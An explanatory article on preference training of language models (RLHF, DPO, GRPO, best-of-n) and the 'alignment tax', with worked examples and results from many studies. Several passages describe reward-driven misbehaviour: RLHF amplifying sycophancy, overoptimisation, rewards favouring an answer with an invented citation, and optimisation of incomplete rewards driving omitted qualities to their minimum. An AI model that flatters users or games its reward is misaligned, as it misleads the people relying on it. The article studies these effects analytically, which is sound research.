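# Combining several preference signals in training: the alignment tax and whether hybrid objectives avoid it

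## What does it mean to train a model on a preference signal?

A language model takes a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and draws one. Developers first train it to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In preference training, which usually comes next, the model produces answers, something scores or ranks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring answers more likely. Those scores or rankings are the *preference signal*. The model being trained is called the *policy*, which here means its probability distribution over answers, and a frozen copy from before preference training is called the *reference model*. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

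Training hard on one signal can make a model worse at things the signal doesn't measure, which researchers call the *alignment tax*. One proposed remedy is a *hybrid objective*, which trains on two or more signals at once. Whether that helps depends on how training on a single signal changes the model, and much of that change can be worked out exactly.

### Where the signal comes from

Preference signals originally came from human comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing a good answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces where labellers also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, on a five- or eight-point scale. Most teams then discard the strength rating and keep only which answer won. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers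 per prompt, and every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because labellers only judge it against the alternatives they see.

Humans can't score every answer that a policy produces during training, so developers usually use a model to score them instead. A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. It is trained on comparisons between answers, which for InstructGPT came from about 33,000 prompts. A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares answers by following written instructions. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as qualities to consider, but the judge gives a single verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert reports that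 judges tend to do worse than reward models on tests of how well they predict preferences.

A *verifier* checks one definite property, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. It typically returns 1 or 0. Some training runs use only this kind of signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other kinds of reasoning, uses correctness as the only reward in its maths stage and deliberately omits a formatting reward.

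Users also provide preference signals. Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and sometimes show two answers and record which one the user picks. Developers can also infer preferences from behaviour, such as closing the tab or asking the same question again. This data is plentiful, but a closed tab could mean that the answer was useless or that it was all the user needed.

### From comparisons to a number

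A pile of comparisons says which answers won, and training needs to know by how much. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

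Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

To fit a reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the comparisons. If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is 2.13. Fitting moves the scores towards the values that best reproduce the labellers' choices.

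This score has no natural zero, since adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. The model also treats disagreement as noise around a single score. If half the labellers prefer brevity and half prefer detail, the data look the same as if every labeller chose at random, and brief and detailed answers get equal fitted scores.

### The objective and its solution

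Given a reward, the obvious thing would be to make its average as high as possible. Developers usually add a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$ over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) justifies the penalty on the grounds that it keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops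 the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward then moves inside the logarithm, which gives $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator doesn't sum to one over all answers, so it isn't yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its own total $Z(x)$ makes it one. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, plus a constant that the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is

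$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take each answer's old probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
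| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

For $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the unscaled weights are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. They sum to 2.79, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the fourth column. Answer B scores better than the reference model's average of 0.7 but still becomes slightly less likely, because C gains so much. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, and C goes from one answer in five under the reference model to four in five.

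With $\beta = 1$, putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged (0.70). The policy in the table gets a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03.

The formula also shows that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the scale of the rewards also controls how strongly they shift the model away from the reference model. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

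Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible text, so practical methods approach the solution without computing $Z(x)$.

### Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO

Best-of-n selection defines a new policy without any training. The reference model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy's exact probabilities when no two rewards are tied. The probability of returning an answer is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than it, minus the chance that all $n$ score strictly lower. In the three-answer example with $n = 4$, answer C comes out with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$, B with 0.35 and A with 0.06. The probabilities for C and A lie between the table's values for the two settings of $\beta$, while B's is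 higher than both. Like $\beta$, $n$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. Only the order of the rewards matters, so the probabilities would be the same if C scored 200 instead of 2. The paper also proves that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which earlier work had used as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For $n = 4$ the bound is 0.64, and the true value in the example is 0.56.

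Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the model, but it skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the part that nobody could compute cancels. Write $h(y)$ for what is left, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer $y$. Putting $\beta h$ in place of the reward in the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself, averaged over pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

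$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

In the table, the log-ratio at $\beta = 1$ is about 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. The gap of 2 equals the difference in their rewards, which matches the algebra. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without that weighting. DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

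Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), by contrast, trains on fresh answers from the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that baseline from the policy's other attempts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its *advantage* is

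$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much credit any one step can get for changing a probability. If a verifier marks one of four answers right, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. If it marks two right, the right answers get 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* filters such groups out. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged.

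The original GRPO keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. Many later projects that train models to reason have dropped it. Lambert links this to longer training runs and to rewards less prone to *overoptimisation*, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, the best policy in the three-answer example is to give answer C every time.

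### What the number leaves out

All of these methods push a model towards answers that score well on one measure, but people want several things from an answer. The standard tool for comparing outcomes on several qualities is the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. Suppose testers rate four versions of a chat model out of ten for helpfulness and accuracy. Version P gets 9 and 4, Q gets 7 and 7, R gets 4 and 9, and S gets 6 and 6. S is off the front because Q beats it on both, while P, Q and R are on it. Moving from Q to P gains two points of helpfulness and loses three of accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. Moving from Q to S lowers both scores. So a fall in accuracy after training may come with a gain in another quality or with no gain at all, and the accuracy score alone isn't enough to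 determine which.

Researchers also use a front to describe the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. This front is known exactly because it consists of the policies that solve the KL-penalised objective for different values of $\beta$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example in which ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the front until $n$ reaches about 50. In the three-answer example the shortfall is small, since the average reward is 1.53 for best-of-4 and 1.55 for the ideal policy at the same distance.

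A policy on that front is efficient only in the sense that it gets the most reward for its distance from the reference model, and that reward is a single number. Lambert writes that modelling preferences, at best, "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". Suppose that answer C, which the reward model scores highest, is the only one of the three with an invented citation. The objective has no term for this flaw. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the share of answers containing the invented citation from 20% to 80%, and the average reward from 0.7 to 1.76. What happens to the qualities that the reward leaves out, and does adding some of them to the objective help?

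## What is the alignment tax, and how large is it?

The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano originally used "alignment tax" to mean the extra expense, delay or loss of product quality a developer must accept to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues were the first to study the tax, in 2021, as the possibility that aligned language models are weaker than the raw models they came from. Later papers mostly use this narrower sense and report the tax as points lost on a benchmark.

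Studies of the alignment tax differ on what gets lost. Many measure losses in general ability, such as mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, which the developers never meant to change. Others measure a quality close to the training target that the preference signal leaves out. For instance, the reward model in the three-answer example couldn't detect the invented citation. A third kind of loss arises only in hybrid objectives, when progress on one reward undoes progress on another.

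These losses need different remedies. A developer can add a neglected quality to the objective if there is a way to score it. General ability is harder to add because it covers everything the model could do before training. Each added signal may also conflict with the others.

### Calculating the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give an explicit formula. Let $J(\theta)$ be a model's average score on a set of ordinary tasks, with $\theta_0$ the model before alignment training and $\theta$ the model after it. The tax is

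$$T(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

A model whose score falls from 73 points to 69 after alignment training has an alignment tax of 4 points, and if the score improves by any amount, the tax is zero.

When $J$ is an average over several benchmarks, the size of the tax depends on whether that floor at zero is applied before or after averaging. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with PPO, using a single reward for safe answers. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 73.35 to 72.21, a tax of 1.14. But that average includes a gain of 5.49 points on HumanEval, a coding test, which partly offsets losses such as the 6.67 points on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Applying the floor to each benchmark before averaging gives a tax of 2.62.

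The formula also leaves out how much safer the model became. A training method that lowers maths scores by two points isn't necessarily better than one that lowers them by six, because it may barely change how often the model gives harmful answers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Without a shared target, two taxes are comparable only when one method both loses less capability and makes the model safer than the other does. For example, on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Alpha-Align lowered general ability by 8.99 points, while TARS lowered it by 0.77 and ended roughly ten points higher on safety.

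### InstructGPT and the bonus in larger models

The best-known early case is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that training GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Labellers preferred the new answers, but they were rating replies to user requests and had no reason to reward these skills.

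The remedy was to keep some of the original training going. Alongside the usual reward and KL penalty, the objective gained a term for ordinary text $z$ from the pretraining data:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The last term is higher when the policy still predicts that text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Mixing in these updates greatly reduced the performance losses, although some remained in reading comprehension and translation. The added term doesn't score the model's answers, so it isn't a preference signal, and the objective isn't hybrid in the sense used here.

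Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, got more encouraging results. According to Canale's summary, preference training weakened some abilities in models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion on questions asked without worked examples. Askell and colleagues had already found that large models lose little when the alignment consists only of a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, though the loss on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, didn't depend on model size.

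Model size alone doesn't explain why InstructGPT showed an alignment tax while Bai and colleagues saw gains in larger models. The InstructGPT models had up to 175 billion parameters, far more than the size at which those gains appeared. The two teams used different preference data and different tests, and either could account for much of the difference.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Later work studied *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning training had raised its maths and science scores but also made it much more willing to answer harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, in two versions. The DirectRefusal examples all contain the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.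 The SafeChain examples contain long and varied reasoning about why the request is a problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
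| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.91 points, more than the whole gain from reasoning training, plausibly because the model learned to think briefly about everything. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions, so the two taxes correspond to very different levels of safety. Accuracy fell by 0.52 points for each percentage-point reduction in harmful answers with DirectRefusal, and by 0.24 with SafeChain. These ratios don't show that SafeChain would have a lower tax at the same level of safety, because nobody knows how much accuracy it would lose if its rate of harmful answers were cut to DirectRefusal's 0.8%.

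Safety training can also reduce capability without making a model safer. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built on the same base, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.49 to 41.41, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Some of these differences rest on very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is three problems, which account for nearly half of the 7.09-point average. DirectRefusal's losses are too large and consistent to be chance, but many published taxes are only a few points and might be. Error bars would help, but they are rare. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

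Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training, but other results give reasons to doubt this. The SafeChain dataset's creators had reported that training on it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, training on SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1.01 points. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, which would make them close to what the model already produces. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* develops the same idea, linking the tax to safety data that differ from the model's own outputs. However, the DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the loss may be small partly because the training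 changed so little.

This experiment is also limited as evidence about preference training because Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers without scoring the answers it writes. They say that reinforcement learning might behave differently.

The comparison by Sun and colleagues includes several methods that do use reinforcement learning. They applied each method to three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and averaged the scores on five benchmarks of maths, coding and knowledge.

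| Method | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR-1 (imitation) | −2.49 | −4.04 | −4.65 |
| Alpha-Align | −1.96 | −5.55 | −8.99 |
| PPO, one safety reward | −1.85 | −3.40 | −1.14 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | −1.73 | −3.75 | −0.86 |
| TARS | +0.10 | −2.01 | −0.77 |
| SAVeR² | +1.45 | −0.68 | +0.49 |

None of the losses here comes close to 31 points, and some entries are gains. All of these methods also made the models considerably safer, so the small taxes aren't just a sign of weak training. SAVeR², the method Sun and colleagues propose, combines four safety rewards and adjusts updates that would harm reasoning. They call the rewards verifiable, although GPT-4o grades them. Sun and colleagues describe the method as effectively eliminating the tax. The loss of 0.68 points at 7 billion parameters is only weak evidence against that, because one AIME problem moves the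 five-benchmark average by 0.67 points.

The table also doesn't support the idea that larger models have a smaller alignment tax. Alpha-Align's tax grows with model size, while the taxes for PPO and GRPO are largest for mid-sized models.

### The same training on two models

Comparing taxes at an equal level of alignment is easier with a model whose alignment strength can be adjusted. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built such models from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained both to imitate dialogues, then used DPO to train one extra layer in each on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with AI ratings. For each token, the model predicts with and without the extra layer, then blends the two predictions according to a setting called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the preference training has no effect, at 1 it has the strength used in training,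 and at 2 the blend extrapolates beyond that strength.

This is roughly equivalent to replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$ in the KL-penalised objective. Moving from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 2$ is therefore like halving $\beta$, which raised answer C from 0.53 to 0.80 in the three-answer example.

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's on difficult requests.

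| λ | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: Arena-Hard | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 8.3 | 57.01 | 54.29 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 30.5 | 60.05 | 54.83 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 45.1 | 60.65 | 56.90 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 50.8 | 57.92 | 59.98 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 50.3 | 54.74 | 61.07 | 34.3 |

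At $\lambda = 2$, both models score 61 on TruthfulQA, but Qwen has lost 16.7 points in maths and Llama 2.3. At the trained strength, Qwen has lost 9.5 points and Llama has gained 3.6. If the models are instead matched on Arena-Hard, at a win rate of about 30%, Qwen is down 4.5 points and Llama is up 0.9. Qwen loses more maths points in every comparison, although it also started 25 points higher and had more to lose.

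Zhu and colleagues say that reasoning ability "decreases slightly", which fairly describes most of their benchmark results but not Qwen's maths results. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen lost only 2.1 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$.

Zhu and colleagues also found a drop in performance closer to the training target. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 2, Qwen's score on the first question rose from 7.43 to 8.51, while its score on the follow-up fell from 7.01 to 5.58. In one case the model solved a puzzle about parked cars and then, when asked to list the car colours in order, listed colours by general popularity. They attribute the drop to UltraFeedback, which contains only single questions and answers. However, ordinary DPO on the whole model, with the same data, raised the follow-up score to 7.80, so this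 is not a clear case of a training signal failing to capture a quality.

So the extra layer is probably partly responsible. It may also have contributed to the GSM8K losses, which Zhu and colleagues measured only for the version with the extra layer. I think these figures are good evidence that the same training can reduce two models' performance by very different amounts, but weaker evidence of how much DPO itself reduces it.

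### Eight runs of the same experiment

Most of the figures so far come from a single training run each. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, repeated one run with eight different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. Yuan also preregistered the study, writing down the analysis and the pass mark in advance. Two of the eight seeds repeat pilot runs whose results Yuan had already seen, so six are new.

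Training changed only 0.034% of the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The 647 preference pairs concerned company filings with the US financial regulator. In 447 of them, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without its numbers and dates. In the other 200, the chosen answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool. The objective was a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer, plus a term that keeps the chosen answers likely.

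Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model must read a passage and return the company's ticker symbol, the section and the date. In the tool-call task, it must write a correct call in a fixed format. In the routing task, it must reply with only one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change | Range over eight seeds |
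| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

With only the six new seeds, the changes are −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50, so the pilot runs aren't driving the result.

A study that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. Yuan's test avoids this by requiring the data to rule out a change of more than five points in either direction. Extraction passed the test. Tool calls narrowly failed because one of the two confidence intervals reached −5.31. Routing also failed, and every seed changed by more than five points.

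Routing accuracy had already fallen to 85% after 20 of the 180 training steps, and it reached a low of 59% on average around the middle of training. At that point, almost a fifth of the replies were labels that don't exist, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These invented labels later became less common, but the model chose the wrong valid label increasingly often, so accuracy recovered only to 64%.

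Yuan tentatively suggests that routing got worse because its one-label replies are the least like the long answers that most of the preference pairs favour, but three tasks are too few to test this. Extraction also had no preference pairs of its own and was almost unharmed, but at least half of its questions shared a company and section with the preference data, which may have helped. The term that keeps the probability of chosen answers high did not prevent the damage to routing, and it included no routing examples. Yuan didn't run a version without the term, so it may still have reduced the damage.

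The study nearly reported a second collapse. Midway through training, extraction accuracy averaged 0.616 under strict matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it has exactly the expected wording. Many of the answers marked wrong had "1" instead of "Item 1", or the reverse. Treating the two as the same raised accuracy on the same outputs to 0.988. Yuan noticed the problem in the pilot and set the corrected rule before the main runs. The right score still depends on the use, because a person wouldn't care about the missing word, but a program that requires "Item 1" might fail.

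### When values move together

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, use "tax" in a rather different sense. They study how trying to change one value affects the others, using ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, power and hedonism. Their dataset has 29,568 items, each pairing an everyday scene with an action that expresses or suppresses a value. Four models judged actions from a held-out part of the dataset before and after an intervention, usually a prompt with a few examples.

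Their first measure divides the average shift in each non-target value by the size of the change in the target value. If security is the target and rises by 0.10 while hedonism falls by 0.05, hedonism's score is −0.5. This is a sensible way to compare interventions of different strengths, and it could work equally well for points lost in maths.

The second measure, the tax itself, is how strongly the shifts in different values correlate across scenes. It rises when values move together, even if they all move in desirable directions. Chen and Shen count this as a drawback because it makes the effect of an intervention less precise. But a high score doesn't show that the model has become worse at anything.

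With prompting, the scores for the whole set of values ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 and had little to do with how far the target moved. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the change in the target ranged from 0.20 to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.11 and 0.13. The formula as printed can't give a score below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If the reported scores leave out these self-correlations, 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values, which is very weak.

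### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Canale addresses size directly, by measuring how much effort it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target. The assumed relationship is

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $B_r$ is the effort needed for a particular risk $r$, and $a_r$ and $\alpha_r$ are constants to estimate. If $\alpha_r$ is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, alignment takes up a growing share of a budget that is proportional to model size.

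On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models state about themselves. A model ten times larger would need about 0.9 times as much compute to correct false answers and three times as much to correct risky dispositions. In a separate analysis of public data on Pythia models, the compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but the data were insufficient to determine whether the true value is below 1.

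These results are mildly encouraging, with two reservations. First, the exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 among the larger models, so the averages may be too optimistic for future models. Second, Canale measured the tax in its original sense, as the extra compute needed for alignment. A model could need little extra compute to align and still lose much of its maths ability.

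Sun and colleagues provide one figure for lost ability in a very large model. They applied SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from January 2025. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while the share of cases in which its reasoning handled the risk correctly rose from 38% to 73%. A loss of 1.34 points is small for such a change. But Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2 points on MMLU while losing 17 on GSM8K, so MMLU could easily miss a larger loss elsewhere.

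Model size explains less of the variation than one might expect. Using a different set of safety examples raised the same model's loss from 7 points to 31. Within a single training recipe, the loss ranged from under 1 point to 30 depending on the task, and changing the scoring rule moved one accuracy figure by 37 points even though the outputs were the same. If a new objective appears to reduce the loss by three or four points, that is little evidence of an improvement unless the tasks, the scoring and the level of safety all stayed the same.

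## Why does training on one signal make other qualities worse?

Training on one preference signal can make another quality worse for three reasons. The reward may leave that quality out, it may contain errors that training amplifies, or the updates may disturb abilities that depend on the same network weights. All three can occur in a single run, but they need different remedies, so it matters which one caused a given decline.

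### Qualities that the reward leaves out

The earlier prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Clarity does not affect the reward. If the answers have clarity scores of 1 (perfectly clear), 0.8 and 0.2, the reference model's average clarity is 0.78, because it gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of C to more than half, and average clarity falls to 0.52. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.33.

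Clarity falls only because the high-scoring answers happen to be unclear, not because the objective penalises it. If A and C swap clarity scores, average clarity starts at 0.54, and the same training raises it to 0.80 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.94 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this. For any trait $g$ of an answer, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective changes the average amount of the trait by

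$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive if the reference model's answers with more of the trait tend to have larger multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$. In the first clarity example at $\beta = 1$, the covariance is −0.73 and $Z$ is 2.79, which gives the drop of 0.26. So whether training raises or lowers the trait depends on how the trait varies with the reward in answers that the model already gives.

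Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy. They took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. On those prompts, best-of-n selection produced sycophantic answers more often as $n$ grew, and on the others it produced them less often. They had measured the reward gap on responses from a different model than the one used for best-of-n selection, so the gap did not guarantee this result.

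They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a trait from becoming more common, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that has it. For example, at $\beta = 0.5$, subtracting 1.39 from answer C's reward would hold the share of answers containing its invented citation at 20% instead of letting it reach 80%. The average original reward would still rise to 1.05, because probability would move from A to B, but without the penalty it would reach 1.76. The penalty is a second preference signal, so this is a small hybrid objective. It works only if the developer can detect invented citations.

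### Competition for limited resources

One reason a quality left out of the training signal may get worse is that it can compete with the qualities the signal rewards. For example, in an answer of fixed length, more detail leaves less room for explanation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this competition in a simple model. The world has $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. Every attribute uses up resources, which limits how much of all of them the world can contain at once. The reward covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, and an optimiser gradually increases the reward as far as the limit allows.

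If this process settles on a final state, every attribute outside the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and get a higher reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

A low value for one attribute may not matter much, so their main theorem concerns total utility. It assumes that, for any level of utility $u$, the achievable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimizing a reward that increases with the attributes it covers but omits at least one eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if this result holds for every incomplete reward,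 the sets must be closed and bounded.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose also that no attribute can be negative, and that the reward is the sum of the attributes it covers.

| Attributes in the reward | Final value of each rewarded attribute | Final utility |
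| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

Each extra attribute in the reward improves the outcome, but optimising three of the four to the limit can still be worse than not optimising at all. This happens if revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two attributes at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. From the same start, optimising only revenue and engagement could raise the total to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, but continuing would reduce it to 14.1, so stopping early would help.

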